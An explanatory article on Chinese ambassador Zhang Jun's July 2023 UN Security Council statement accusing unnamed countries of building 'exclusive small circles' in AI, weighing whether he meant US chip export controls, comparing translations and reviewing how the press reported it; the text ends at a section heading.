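# China's July 2023 Security Council criticism of "exclusive small circles" in AI

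## The meeting, the chip controls and the phrase before July 2023

On 18 July 2023 the United Nations Security Council held its first formal meeting on artificial intelligence. In his statement, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, accused unnamed developed countries of forming "exclusive small circles" (排他性小圈子) that hold back the technological progress of others. Chinese diplomats use "small circles" for groups of states that shut others out. Zhang did not mention chips or export controls, the government rules that forbid or license the sale of listed goods, software or know-how abroad. It is still natural to read his remark as a complaint about such controls, which the United States had used since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Judging that reading requires knowing how the chip dispute stood that week and how long Chinese officials had already been using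 the phrase.

### The meeting

The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and its presidency rotates monthly. The United Kingdom held it in July 2023 and made a meeting on AI one of the main events of its month. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, was to chair the meeting, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before by Security Council Report, an independent monitoring group. The preview listed three briefers: UN Secretary-General António Guterres; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American AI company Anthropic; and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its monthly forecast of 2 July, the group had still expected Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the Chinese investor Kai-Fu Lee to brief the Council.

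The forecast for the meeting was "No outcome is anticipated", meaning no resolution and no vote. Britain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a short concept note asking members how they could promote safe and responsible AI and how the Council might watch for AI-driven threats to peace. The meeting also supported a British campaign on AI safety. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced in June that Britain would host the first major summit on the subject that autumn, so there was already a question about who would take part. Security Council Report predicted that some members would raise the widening technological divide between rich and poor countries, and that members would disagree about whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI.

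Guterres (2023) argued in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* that the need for global standards made the UN "the ideal place" to set them. He welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI, modelled on agencies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and asked for AI that bridges social, digital and economic divides. A Chinese complaint about exclusion therefore fitted the agenda reasonably well.

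At Council meetings of this kind, the president calls on the members one by one after the briefers finish, and each reads out a statement that its government has prepared. The UN Security Council's record of a meeting on 14 June 2023, five weeks earlier, shows this routine. The president gave the floor to members "who wish to make statements", and they spoke in turn, most of them first thanking the same briefers. A few made numbered points, including Zhang, who made four. Diplomats seldom improvise at these meetings, so a pointed phrase from Zhang is best treated as the Chinese government's language rather than his own.

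Zhang speaks in Chinese at the Council, and interpreters translate him live. The UN later publishes a verbatim record, its official transcript, in six languages (document S/PV.9381 for the AI meeting). His words in that record are a translation in every language but Chinese. Chinese state media and the Chinese mission often publish their own English versions, which can differ from the UN's.

### The chip dispute in the week of the speech

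Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers repeatedly for weeks. Graphics processors suit this work because they can do thousands of these multiplications at once. The biggest models need thousands of such chips working together and constantly exchanging results, so slow connections between them leave fast processors idle. A developer can still train a model on weaker chips, but needs more of them, more electricity and more time.

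The American rules of 7 October 2022 restricted chips based on both processing speed and connection speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, required a licence to send a chip to China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. That score is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100, then the standard AI chip of the American company Nvidia, only just met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and its connection runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

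Nvidia had expected this, because the US government had told it by letter on 26 August 2022 that it would need licences to sell the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. It responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with the connection between chips cut to 400 gigabytes per second, which it could still sell in China without a licence in July 2023. So at the time of Zhang's speech, the controls made Chinese AI training slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

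Two other parts of the October rules dealt with making chips rather than buying them. One restricted American equipment and parts bound for Chinese factories that could produce advanced chips, which the rules defined as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with non-planar transistors; DRAM memory at 18 nanometres or below; and NAND flash memory with 128 layers or more. The other barred American citizens, permanent residents and companies from supporting the development or production of such chips at those factories without a licence, even if every item involved came from a third country.

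American equipment makers have strong rivals in Japan and the Netherlands, so the US chip controls would have been much less effective if those two governments had not joined. Both adopted controls of their own in 2023. China then announced controls on two metals that chipmakers use.

| Government | Announced | In force | What needed a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 October 2022 | In stages, 7 to 21 October 2022 | Advanced AI chips, chipmaking equipment, support by US persons |
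| Japan | 23 May 2023 | 23 July 2023 | 23 types of chipmaking equipment |
| Netherlands | 30 June 2023 | 1 September 2023 | Advanced chipmaking equipment, including some immersion lithography machines |
| China | 3 July 2023 | 1 August 2023 | Gallium and germanium products |

When Zhang spoke, the Japanese rules were five days from taking effect and the Dutch rules about six weeks away, so Beijing had a recent example it could cite of a "circle" of developed countries organised around chips. The American rules single out China (with Macau added in early 2023), while the Japanese and Dutch rules cover exports in general and name no target. China's own announcement on gallium and germanium, from the commerce ministry and the customs administration, also named no target and cited national security. China produces most of the world's supply of both metals, which are used in specialised semiconductors,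 fibre optics and infrared equipment, and most observers saw the measure as retaliation.

China was already responding to the American controls in other ways. It had opened a case against them at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in May 2023 its internet regulator barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying products from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. On 17 July, the day before the Council met, the American semiconductor industry's trade association publicly asked the Biden administration to hold off on further restrictions.

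### "Small yard, high fence"

The best-known slogan in this dispute, "small yard, high fence," is American. It grew out of an old argument that export controls work better when a government strictly protects the few items that matter most instead of trying to protect everything. Defense Secretary Robert Gates made that case in 2010, when he proposed higher walls around fewer, more critical items. The analysts Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks brought the phrase into the China debate in an October 2018 *Foreign Affairs* article, using it to argue for restraint and against cutting scientific and commercial ties wholesale.

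Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, adopted the slogan "small yard, high fence" to describe policy. In a speech on 12 October 2022, five days after the chip rules came out, he said that chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard and that the fence had to be high. He used the slogan again in April 2023 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he stressed that the measures were narrow.

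In Chinese the slogan became 小院高墙, literally "small courtyard, high wall", and Chinese officials use it as an accusation. Sullivan meant the small size of the yard to be reassuring, but Chinese officials leave that out and object to the wall. Chinese leaders were making this criticism before the October rules existed. In a single passage of a video address to the World Economic Forum in January 2022, Xi Jinping condemned building small yards with high walls, forming exclusive small circles and stretching "national security" to hold back other countries' economic and technological progress. Xinhua (2022), China's state news agency, reported that at a Council meeting on Ukraine on 24 August 2022, two days before the American letter to Nvidia, Zhang blamed certain countries for "insisting on decoupling and building 'small yard, high fence'".

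### "Small circles" before 2023

小圈子 is an ordinary, unflattering Chinese word for a clique. The Communist Party also uses it for factions among its own members. In foreign policy, China has used it mainly to criticise American alliances and partnerships. Xi warned against "small circles" and a new cold war at the World Economic Forum's online meeting in January 2021. In March 2022 Foreign Minister Wang Yi applied the idea to American policy in Asia, objecting to three groups that are not chip arrangements: the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, the Quad (the United States, Japan, India and Australia) and AUKUS, the defence pact of Australia, Britain and the United States.

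Zhang brought the phrase into the Council's discussions of technology, and he did not always mean the same thing by it. At a meeting on cybersecurity in June 2021, he called for rules that all countries could accept, free from the influence of "small circles and group politics", according to Wang's South China Morning Post report, *China's UN envoy calls for equality in shaping cyberspace norms*. There he was objecting to a few governments writing the norms of cyberspace for everyone else.

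By 23 May 2022 the phrase had become a complaint about being denied technology. The United States held the Security Council presidency that month and had convened a meeting on digital technology and security. Zhang's fourth and last point was that countries should not politicise technology. The Chinese record, the UN Security Council's *维护国际和平与安全* (2022) (the title is the agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security"), shows that he accused the governments of a few countries of forming 排他性的"小圈子", exclusive "small circles", to protect their monopoly in science and technology. He then accused them of technology blockades (技术封锁) and bullying. The UN Security Council's English record has "exclusive circles and clubs under so-called strategies or frameworks" for the phrase.

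This is the closest precedent for the July 2023 remark. The same speaker used the same adjective and noun in the same chamber, and linked them to blocked technology. It also repeats Xi's formula from four months earlier, including the charge of stretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全概念). The UN's translators rendered this rather unclearly as having "generalized" the concept.

When Zhang spoke in May 2022, he used the words "strategies" and "frameworks", which are in quotation marks in the Chinese record and point fairly clearly to two American projects. Washington had published its Indo-Pacific Strategy in February, and Biden launched the Indo-Pacific Economic Framework, an economic partnership that left China out, in Tokyo on the day of the meeting. Zhang named neither, but a moment later he urged "the countries concerned" to stop creating divisions in the Asia-Pacific. He also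 objected to the suppression of other countries' high-technology companies, and China Daily used that point as the headline of its report, *UN envoy* (Minlu Zhang, 2022). The obvious case was Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which had been under American export restrictions since 2019. He cannot have meant the October rules, which came more than four months later.

So the phrase is older than the AI chip controls, and its use in a speech does not by itself show that the speaker meant them. But by 2022 Zhang had used it about blocked access to technology as well as about diplomatic clubs. In the same speech he recalled a General Assembly resolution, sponsored by China and 26 other countries, that urged governments to lift unreasonable restrictions on developing countries' peaceful use of technology, so Beijing was already presenting its own grievance as one that the developing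 world shared.

### Zhang's remarks of June 2023

Zhang repeated the charge about walls at a Council meeting on 14 June, five weeks before the AI meeting. The United Arab Emirates had called the June meeting to discuss human fraternity and peace. The consultancy Trivium China's *Ain't no yard small enough, ain't no fence high enough* (2023) reported on 19 June that he had criticized "some countries", which it identified as the United States, for building "small courtyards and high fences" around technology exports.

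The passage comes in the last of Zhang's four points, on shared development. He argued that certain countries wanted to keep their dominant position. In the UN Security Council's English record, he accused them of imposing sweeping technological and economic sanctions, calling for decoupling and severed supply chains, and building "small, high-walled silos". Decoupling and cutting supply chains are commonly paired in Chinese as 脱钩断链, often translated as "decoupling and breaking chains". Zhang called such acts immoral and unsustainable, and soon afterwards spoke against "technological strangleholds and economic coercion".

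The "silos" are almost certainly the small courtyard with its high wall, though few English readers would recognise the slogan. In China Daily, *Chinese envoy calls for respect for diversity of civilizations* (Minlu Zhang, 2023) is even vaguer, quoting the ambassador as saying that some countries "construct barriers around their own interests". But the same report has "technological blockades" where the UN's translators wrote of technology sanctions. A reader searching for either slogan in English could miss the speech.

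Trivium's interpretation is sensible, because by June 2023 the chip rules were eight months old and no other American technology measure against China had drawn comparable attention. But the words "around tech exports" are Trivium's. Zhang spoke of sanctions, supply chains and strangleholds, without mentioning chips.

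## What Zhang Jun said, in Chinese and in English

Most of Zhang's speech on 18 July set out, in fairly general terms, how China thought governments should handle AI. In the UN Security Council's Chinese record, the sentence about small circles takes up about 60 of roughly 2,000 characters, and a second criticism a few lines later adds about 20.

### The five principles

Zhang began with the benefits of AI in fields such as research and medicine, then listed concerns about privacy, false information, inequality, job disruption, and misuse by terrorists. He called AI a "double-edged sword" and said its effects would depend on how people used and regulated it. He wanted governments to work out guiding principles together, with the UN coordinating, and he offered five of his own as "preliminary observations". Each has a four-character name in Chinese.

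Under "ethics first" (伦理先行), he said that AI should be people-centred and serve good ends, or it might bolt like a wild horse. He also said that each country should be free to set rules that suit its own conditions and stage of development. Under "safety and control" (安全可控), he asked for early warning of risks, testing throughout an AI system's life, and an assurance that machines will not kill on their own. He said that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments, and that leading technology companies should make clear who is responsible for what they build.

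"Fairness and benefits for all" (公平普惠) was about developing countries. Zhang argued that they need equal access to AI technology, products and services to close the gap between North and South, and that they should have more say in decisions about AI. The accusation comes at the end of this passage, so it sounds like a complaint on behalf of poorer countries. Zhang never said that China itself had lost anything.

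Under "inclusiveness and openness" (包容开放), he argued that open cooperation is the best way to balance technological progress against safety. His other criticism came here, in half a sentence opposing two practices that he named only by their slogans. He then called for governments, international organisations, researchers, companies and the public to work together under the UN. Under "peaceful use" (和平利用), he discussed AI for sustainable development, proposed that the Council study how AI affects armed conflicts, and appealed to all countries not to use AI to seek military dominance or undermine the sovereignty of others.

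He finished with China's own record, including its 2017 national AI plan, an informal Council meeting on emerging technologies that it hosted in 2021, and two position papers it had submitted to the UN, one on military AI and one on ethics.

### The accusation, phrase by phrase

The subject of the sentence is 个别发达国家. 发达国家 can mean "developed country" or "developed countries", since Chinese nouns have no plural ending. 个别 means "individual" or "one or two". It suggests a very small number, fewer than 一些, the ordinary word for "some". The phrase could therefore refer to one country or to more than one.

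**谋求科技霸权** means "seek hegemony in science and technology". Zhang put 为 ("in order to") before the phrase, which makes hegemony the motive and everything that follows a means to it. He used the same verb and noun when discussing peaceful use, where he opposed using AI to seek military hegemony (谋求军事霸权). There he was appealing to every country, without accusing any of them.

**构建排他性小圈子** means "build exclusive small circles". 排他性 literally means "having the quality of shutting others out". Zhang used the verb 构建, "construct", both for the circles he criticised other countries for building and, near the end of the speech, for the "community with a shared future for mankind", Xi Jinping's phrase for the international order that China says it wants.

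**恶意阻挠他国技术发展** means "maliciously obstruct other countries' technological development". The words just before it, 以种种借口和行动, mean "with all kinds of pretexts and actions". "Pretexts" implies that Zhang thinks the obstructing countries give false reasons for what they do, but he did not say what those reasons are.

**人为制造科技壁垒** means "artificially create technological barriers". 壁垒 originally meant a rampart and is now the usual word for a trade barrier. It could cover a tariff, a technical standard or a ban on selling chips.

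The sentence ends with the stock diplomatic statement that China firmly opposes this. The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in it. Zhang was accusing these countries of obstructing technology in general, and only the setting makes this a complaint about AI.

### One country or several

The English versions differ on how many countries Zhang accused. The UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), the English edition of the verbatim record, has "Certain developed countries", while AGORA's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) has the singular "A certain developed country". AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies run by the Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University, collected its unofficial copy of the text in January 2025.

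AGORA's text is most likely the English translation that the Chinese mission prepared. It reads like a statement written for delivery and ends with "I thank you, Mr. President". It was also in circulation by the day after the meeting, when a Xinhua report in China Daily, *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023), gave the accusation in exactly the same words, including the singular.

The plural dates from the meeting itself. Digital Watch's *UNSC meeting*, from a Geneva-based digital policy service, includes a transcript of the live English interpretation. The transcript is rough (a UN crime research institute appears as "UNIQLO"), but it clearly has "certain developed countries". Much of the rest matches AGORA's text nearly word for word, so the interpreter probably had the prepared English text and either changed the singular to a plural or was working from a slightly different copy.

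The UN's English record seems to be a corrected version of that interpretation. Both contain the phrase "efforts to build their exclusive small clubs", which AGORA's text lacks. Both also refer to a "pause button" for AI, where Zhang said "stop button" (停止键) and AGORA's text has "stop". The UN's editors restored some of what the interpreter had dropped, including the pretexts.

The French, Russian and Arabic records are plural too, but they repeat the English plural and are not independent evidence for it. All three also have the pause button. The Russian translators listed a "dominant position in the market" among the principles of China's 2017 AI plan. Zhang had said 市场主导, "led by the market". The UN's English record has "market leadership", which the Russian translators evidently worked from.

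| Version | Who is accused | What they build | 小院高墙 ("small yard, high fence") |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, Chinese | 个别发达国家 | 排他性小圈子 | 小院高墙 |
| UN Security Council, English | "Certain developed countries" | "exclusive small clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |
| Digital Watch, live interpretation | "certain developed countries" | "exclusive small clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |
| AGORA | "A certain developed country" | "exclusive small clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |
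| China Daily, Xinhua report | "A certain developed country" | "exclusive small clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |
| UN Security Council, French | "certains pays développés" | "petits clubs exclusifs" | "clubs exclusifs" |
| UN Security Council, Russian | "a number of developed countries" | "small exclusive clubs" | "closed clubs" |
| UN Security Council, Arabic | "some developed countries" | "small exclusive clubs" | "exclusive clubs" |

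*The Russian and Arabic entries are English translations.*

The difference matters because most English readers would take "a certain developed country" to mean the United States. "Certain developed countries" criticizes more than one country and fits more easily with the idea of a circle, although one country can also build a circle by recruiting others. The Chinese can mean either, so the singular in English reflects a translator's decision and doesn't prove that Zhang meant one country. If the translator worked for the Chinese mission, the singular is some evidence of how Zhang's own staff understood the sentence. It is not strong evidence, because the Chinese state broadcaster's report, CGTN's *China backs UN to build guiding principles for AI* (2023), has "certain developed countries".

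The Chinese edition of the record is the one to use for Zhang's exact wording. He spoke in Chinese, and the UN states on the record's first page that corrections should be made only to the original languages.

### Circles, clubs and missing clauses

The literal translation "exclusive small circles" comes from *Chinese envoy calls for multilateralism in AI governance* (Minlu Zhang, 2023), published in the Chinese newspaper China Daily on 20 July. The article also uses the singular "a certain developed country". The phrase "small circles" does not appear in the UN's English record. "Clubs" is a reasonable translation but politer, because people join clubs openly and 小圈子 suggests a clique.

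The versions also connect the parts of the sentence differently. In the Chinese, countries find excuses to obstruct others, and the UN's English keeps this link. In AGORA's text, the country "seeks to build exclusive small clubs with various excuses and actions", which attaches the excuses to the clubs instead. Minlu Zhang's version links the excuses to the obstruction but omits the artificial barriers. The UN's French makes the barriers one of the ways countries obstruct others, whereas Zhang Jun listed them as a separate charge.

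Readers who saw only a summary may have missed the accusation. CGTN kept the hegemony, the obstruction and the barriers but not the small circles. Global Times' *AI development highlights necessity of building a community with a shared future* (2023) reported that Zhang opposed technological hegemony and artificial barriers, without mentioning who was responsible for them. A longer summary in China Daily (2023) on 24 July covered all five principles and his opposition to "exclusive clubs", but left out the accusation. The UN press release *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* has a full paragraph on Zhang's speech, which covers ethics, safety and equal access for developing countries but contains no criticism of anyone.

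### The slogan that disappeared in English

The UN's English version loses more in the principle of inclusiveness and openness. Zhang opposed 各种形式的"小院高墙"、"脱钩断链", which means "small yard, high fence" and "decoupling and breaking chains" in all their forms. The English version has "various forms of exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection", and omits the quotation marks that the Chinese record puts around both slogans.

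An English reader who saw "exclusive small clubs" a few lines earlier will naturally take "exclusive clubs" as a repetition. In Chinese, Zhang made two separate complaints. He objected to who belongs to a "small circle" of countries, and to how strictly the owner of a "small yard with a high fence" guards the technologies inside it. A Chinese listener who followed the news would have recognised the yard and fence as Jake Sullivan's slogan, but someone reading the UN's English would have had no reason to think of Washington.

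Someone probably dropped the slogan before the UN's translators did. AGORA's text already has "exclusive clubs, decoupling and disconnection", as do the reports by Xinhua, CGTN and Minlu Zhang. If AGORA's text is the mission's, China's own translators removed the speech's most recognisable allusion to American policy. They may have wanted to soften it for an international audience, or thought a literal translation would sound odd. They could have kept it, since the UN's translators had at least preserved the wall in their record of the June meeting.

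"Disconnection" is a poor translation of the other slogan, 断链. The chain in 断链 is a supply chain, but in a speech about AI "disconnection" could just as easily suggest unplugging a computer network. The Russian record is even less accurate, because it translates the pair as "discord and disunity" and loses the economic meaning entirely.

This half-sentence is closer to the chip dispute than the better-known sentence about small circles, because it uses Washington's slogan and refers to supply chains. But Zhang did not link it to any country. "Developed countries" is the subject of only the earlier sentence, and here he was asking everyone to oppose certain practices.

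### Phrases that are not in the speech

Zhang spoke of hegemony, obstruction and barriers. Some accounts wrongly say that in this speech he condemned countries that draw ideological lines, or attacked "technology monopolies and blockades". The words for ideology (意识形态), monopoly (垄断) and blockade (封锁) do not appear in the Chinese record of his speech, and the English versions contain nothing equivalent.

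The mistake is understandable because Chinese diplomats have used all of these phrases, several of them close to this date. Zhang Jun spoke of monopoly and technology blockades at the Council in May 2022. The language about ideology comes from later texts, including the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that China announced in October 2023. Minlu Zhang (2024), in *China's envoy*, reported a similar objection to "discriminatory barriers" from Zhang Jun's successor, Fu Cong, at a Council meeting on AI in December 2024.

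The borrowed phrases make the July speech sound more specific than it was. From Beijing's side, "blockade" fairly describes a rule that stops Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese customers, whereas "barrier" could mean almost any obstacle. A complaint about ideological lines would refer to groups of democracies and the values they require of members, a subject Zhang did not raise.

Zhang was less specific in July than in his Council speeches of May 2022 and June 2023. This time he did not mention sanctions or the stretching of the concept of national security. The closest he came to the security argument for export controls was the word "pretexts".

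## Whom the speech was aimed at, and how it was reported

No speaker at the Council on 18 July 2023 mentioned export controls in the roughly two hours of statements covered by the English verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *Maintenance of international peace and security* (2023). Manuel Gonçalves, Mozambique's deputy foreign minister, came closest when he said that some parts of the world have far more computing power, data and electricity than others, but he blamed nobody for this. The argument that Zhang Jun meant the American chip controls therefore depends on his wording and on other events that summer.

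### The case for the chip controls

The best evidence that Zhang meant the United States is the verb he used in the UN Security Council's Chinese record, where he accuses the unnamed countries of obstructing (阻挠) the technological development of others. The United States was openly slowing China's progress in advanced chips at the time. Its limits on chipmaking equipment and expertise fit Zhang's words especially well because they made it harder for China to develop its own chip industry.

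A few lines later he opposed Jake Sullivan's "small yard, high fence". Trivium had already read his similar attack in June as a complaint about American technology exports. The July speech was evidently aimed at Washington's policies.

The next day, Global Times, a tabloid that belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper group, discussed the speech alongside the chip dispute. Its commentary, *How will US weaponize AI for its technological hegemony?* (2023), begins with the Council meeting and quickly turns to the United States. It quotes Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warning that the Chinese Communist Party could set the rules for AI. It also cites a report that the Biden administration was preparing to restrict Chinese companies' use of American cloud-computing services, through which a company may still be able to rent time on restricted chips it cannot buy.

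The commentary then invites readers to look at Washington's "chip suppression" and imagine what rules the US might write for AI. Later, it repeats Zhang's accusation almost word for word without crediting him, warning of harm to developing countries if "some countries maliciously obstruct the technological development of other countries". It mentions Zhang only at the end, where it contrasts his five principles with the priorities of American politicians.

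Global Times does not say that Zhang meant the United States, and a newspaper commentary is not a foreign ministry statement. But the article uses his words and criticizes only the United States, so at least one state newspaper thought they suited the chip dispute. It also links the two complaints by treating the chip controls as a warning about American rule-making on AI.

Other American measures fit Zhang's sentence too. The export restrictions on Huawei were still in force, and Washington was drafting limits on American investment in Chinese chips and AI, which President Biden ordered three weeks after the meeting. Zhang spoke of technology in general, so the safer reading is that he probably meant American technology restrictions, of which the chip controls were the most important, rather than the chip controls alone.

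### Why naming no country proves little

Several speakers at the meeting criticised countries without naming them. Jeffrey DeLaurentis, the American representative, said, "No Member State should use AI to censor, constrain, repress or disempower people". China was surely one of the countries he had in mind. Takei Shunsuke, Japan's state minister for foreign affairs, said that AI "should not be a tool for rulers". Ferit Hoxha of Albania accused "some countries" of spreading false information and interfering in other countries' democratic processes.

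Speakers were free to name the countries they criticized, and some did. Nicolas de Rivière of France mentioned Russia's war against Ukraine when he discussed disinformation. Dmitry Polyanskiy of Russia, who spoke last, went much further and blamed "the West, led by the United States" for undermining trust in its own technology. He accused American intelligence services of interfering in large technology companies, and Meta of permitting posts that called for killing Russians. Even he did not mention chips, although the United States had imposed sweeping technology controls on Russia after the 2022 invasion.

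Zhang chose not to name Washington. He may have wanted to speak as a defender of developing countries rather than as one side in a trade dispute.

If Zhang accused countries in the plural, that would count against the idea that he meant only the United States, but not against the idea that he was complaining about chip controls. Japan and the Netherlands would be obvious candidates because of their new chipmaking controls, and Japan was on the Security Council at the time. In 2022 the United States had also proposed a semiconductor group with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often called "Chip 4".

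### Closed forums for writing AI rules

Zhang may instead have been complaining that a few rich countries were writing the rules for AI without China. He had used "small circles" in this way about cyberspace in June 2021, as Wang reported.

China had recent examples to object to. In May 2023 the G7, a group of rich democracies that excludes China, had begun talks on generative AI called the Hiroshima AI Process. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, included it in a list of "important partners" in his speech to the Council. Takei, who spoke next, said Japan was proud to have launched it. Cleverly also described Britain's plan for an AI safety summit that autumn, which, according to Security Council Report, was meant to help countries develop a shared approach to the risks. Britain had not yet decided whether to invite China, though it eventually did.

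Cleverly's first principle was that AI should support freedom and democracy, and Takei wanted its development to be consistent with "our democratic values". Neither minister argued for keeping others out, though a Chinese diplomat could easily have heard these statements as conditions for membership. Cleverly's list of useful institutions included the G20 and several UN bodies, to which China belongs, and he wanted "the widest coalition" of countries and other participants. Takei praised the UN's ability to bring people together.

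Zhang's statement was probably written before he heard these two speeches, but its drafters would have known about both projects, which were already public.

The accusation also comes straight after Zhang's request for developing countries to have more say in decisions about AI, so a listener could reasonably have thought of the G7 on hearing "exclusive small circles".

The rest of the sentence fits this reading poorly. A G7 discussion of AI principles does not obstruct anyone's technological development, since a Chinese company left out of the Hiroshima process could still train and sell models. The company might later have to meet standards that China had no part in writing. Zhang could fairly have called those a barrier, but "maliciously obstruct" would be a strange way to describe them. His word for "certain", 个别, also suggests one or two countries rather than the G7's seven.

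Zhang discussed rule-making elsewhere in the speech without accusing anyone. Near the beginning, he supported a central coordinating role for the UN and the full participation of all countries. Near the end, he cited a Chinese government paper from February 2023 that proposed an international mechanism, open to everyone, on AI security. Either passage would have been a natural place to criticize closed forums if they had been his main grievance.

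Brazil and Ghana complained that the Security Council itself was too small a forum. Sérgio França Danese of Brazil thought the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat, was the best place for a long-term discussion of AI. Harold Agyeman of Ghana said that work on AI principles should not be "the preserve of the Security Council". Unlike both men, Zhang did not identify a forum or say who else should be involved in his sentence about small circles.

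American technology restrictions are therefore the better explanation of the sentence as a whole. The words "exclusive small circles" alone could also refer to closed forums, and Zhang may have been happy with both meanings. Chinese diplomats have at least sometimes distinguished between the two. China Daily reported that in December 2024 Zhang's successor, Fu Cong, objected both to rules that a few countries impose on others and to "small circles targeting certain countries".

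### What the news reports carried

Reuters reported the American criticism of unnamed countries but not Zhang's. Its report, which the Pakistan edition of the Saudi newspaper Arab News published as *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023), began with China's warning that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the American warning against using it to censor or repress people. It went on to quote Zhang on the "double-edged sword" and described his support for the UN's role, but left out his remarks about small circles, hegemony and obstruction. The South China Morning Post in Hong Kong ran the same report as *China says AI should not become a 'runaway horse'*.

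*UN Security Council Debates Virtues, Failings of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the American government's international broadcaster, VOA, quotes Zhang on terrorism and DeLaurentis on disinformation but omits both men's criticism of other governments. The United Nations press release also omits both criticisms, although it includes Polyanskiy's claim that the West "has no ethical qualms" about hateful AI content on social networks. A New York Times article on the meeting was headlined "U.N. Officials Urge Regulation of Artificial Intelligence". OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, recommended the article and highlighted a remark by Jack Clark of Anthropic, who compared AI development to building engines without understanding combustion.

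Chinese state media were more likely to report the accusation, but their news stories did not explain it. Xinhua, CGTN and Minlu Zhang of China Daily all reported most of it without mentioning the United States or chips. For a news story that Village Voice News reposted, Global Times interviewed four Chinese experts, who talked mainly about military AI and regulation. Wang Peng, of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, came closest to the accusation when he warned against countries isolating themselves "due to vicious competition".

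| Report | Zhang's accusation | American warning about repression | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, in Arab News | No | Yes | No |
| VOA | No | No | No |
| United Nations press release | No | No | No |
| China Daily, Xinhua report | Yes | No | No |
| China Daily, Minlu Zhang | Yes, without the barriers | No | No |
| CGTN | Yes, without the small circles | No | No |
| Global Times, news report | In part, with nobody accused | No | No |
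| Global Times interviews, in Village Voice News | No | No | No |
| Global Times, commentary | Repeated without credit | No | Yes |

Only the Global Times commentary mentions the chip dispute, and it does not say that Zhang was referring to it. None of these reports quotes an analyst who connects his remarks to the dispute. Trivium was interpreting his June speech.

There is little sign that people were publicly interpreting the July speech as an attack on chip controls that week, so it would be an exaggeration to write that observers "widely read" it that way. The interpretation is reasonable, but it has to be based on Zhang's words and the circumstances.

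### The American case and the Chinese objection

DeLaurentis spoke immediately after Zhang and did not answer the accusation. He described American work on AI safety and civil rights, and asked other countries to endorse a proposed declaration on the responsible military use of AI. He mentioned the Council's experience with "dual-use capabilities", meaning technologies with both civilian and military uses. Export controls largely concern such technologies, but his point was about working with companies and civil society. He did not ask to speak again, and the meeting ended after Polyanskiy's statement. His silence is weak evidence of whether Washington had an answer, since he too was probably reading a prepared text.

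American officials had already defended the chip rules in October 2022, when the Commerce Department published them and argued that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. The same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a system that picks military targets. China also has a policy, known as military-civil fusion, of sharing technology between civilian companies and its armed forces, so American officials were unwilling to rely on a buyer's promise of civilian use.

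In April 2023 Sullivan denied that the controls were a "technology blockade". He said they covered a narrow set of technologies and were not aimed at emerging economies. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, said that month that the United States was not trying to stifle China's economic and technological modernisation.

Zhang alleged both obstruction and a malicious motive. The United States can hardly deny the obstruction, since its export controls are meant to keep China from buying and making certain chips. The dispute is about the motive and about how much a government may restrict in the name of security.

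Beijing's best evidence on motive is a speech Sullivan gave in September 2022, three weeks before the rules. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in fields such as advanced chips. This is a much broader goal than keeping chips away from the Chinese military. The rules were also broad, setting limits by a chip's performance, so a Chinese hospital needed the same licence as a weapons laboratory.

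The best American reply is that a narrower rule would not have worked. An exporter that sells a chip to a hospital cannot reliably know where the chip will be a year later or who will be using it. The United States could also point to the trade it had not restricted, including sales of the A800 chip. Trade in goods between the two countries reached a record of about $690 billion in 2022. A government trying to hold back the whole Chinese economy would have restricted far more.

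China's case at the World Trade Organization raises the question of who decides what counts as security. The organisation's rules let a member take certain actions that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests. The United States maintains that each government judges this for itself and that trade panels should not review its decision. China objects that a government could then justify almost any restriction by calling it a security measure. Zhang expressed the same suspicion with the word "pretexts". Xi Jinping was still objecting to the "overstretching" of national security in July 2026, according to *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026).

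The objection is serious, because an exception that each government interprets for itself has no clear limit. But China had just cited national security to justify its own controls on gallium and germanium, which weakens its position when it objects to security-based export controls in general. Its stronger argument is that the American controls go too far.

Zhang's charge was least convincing as a complaint on behalf of developing countries. In July 2023 most of the countries he was speaking for did not need an American licence to buy Nvidia's best chips. The United States extended the licence requirement to more than forty other countries that October, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them.

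## How China repeated and changed the charge, 2023 to 2026

On 17 October 2023, the United States published wider chip rules, which covered more than forty other countries. The rules no longer used connection speed to decide which chips needed a licence, so Nvidia would need one for the A800, which it had slowed down for Chinese buyers. A day later, at a forum in Beijing, Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative. Chinese officials must have drafted most of it before they saw the new rules, although the timing makes it look like a reply. Zhang Jun had already made several of the same complaints in July.

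### The Global AI Governance Initiative

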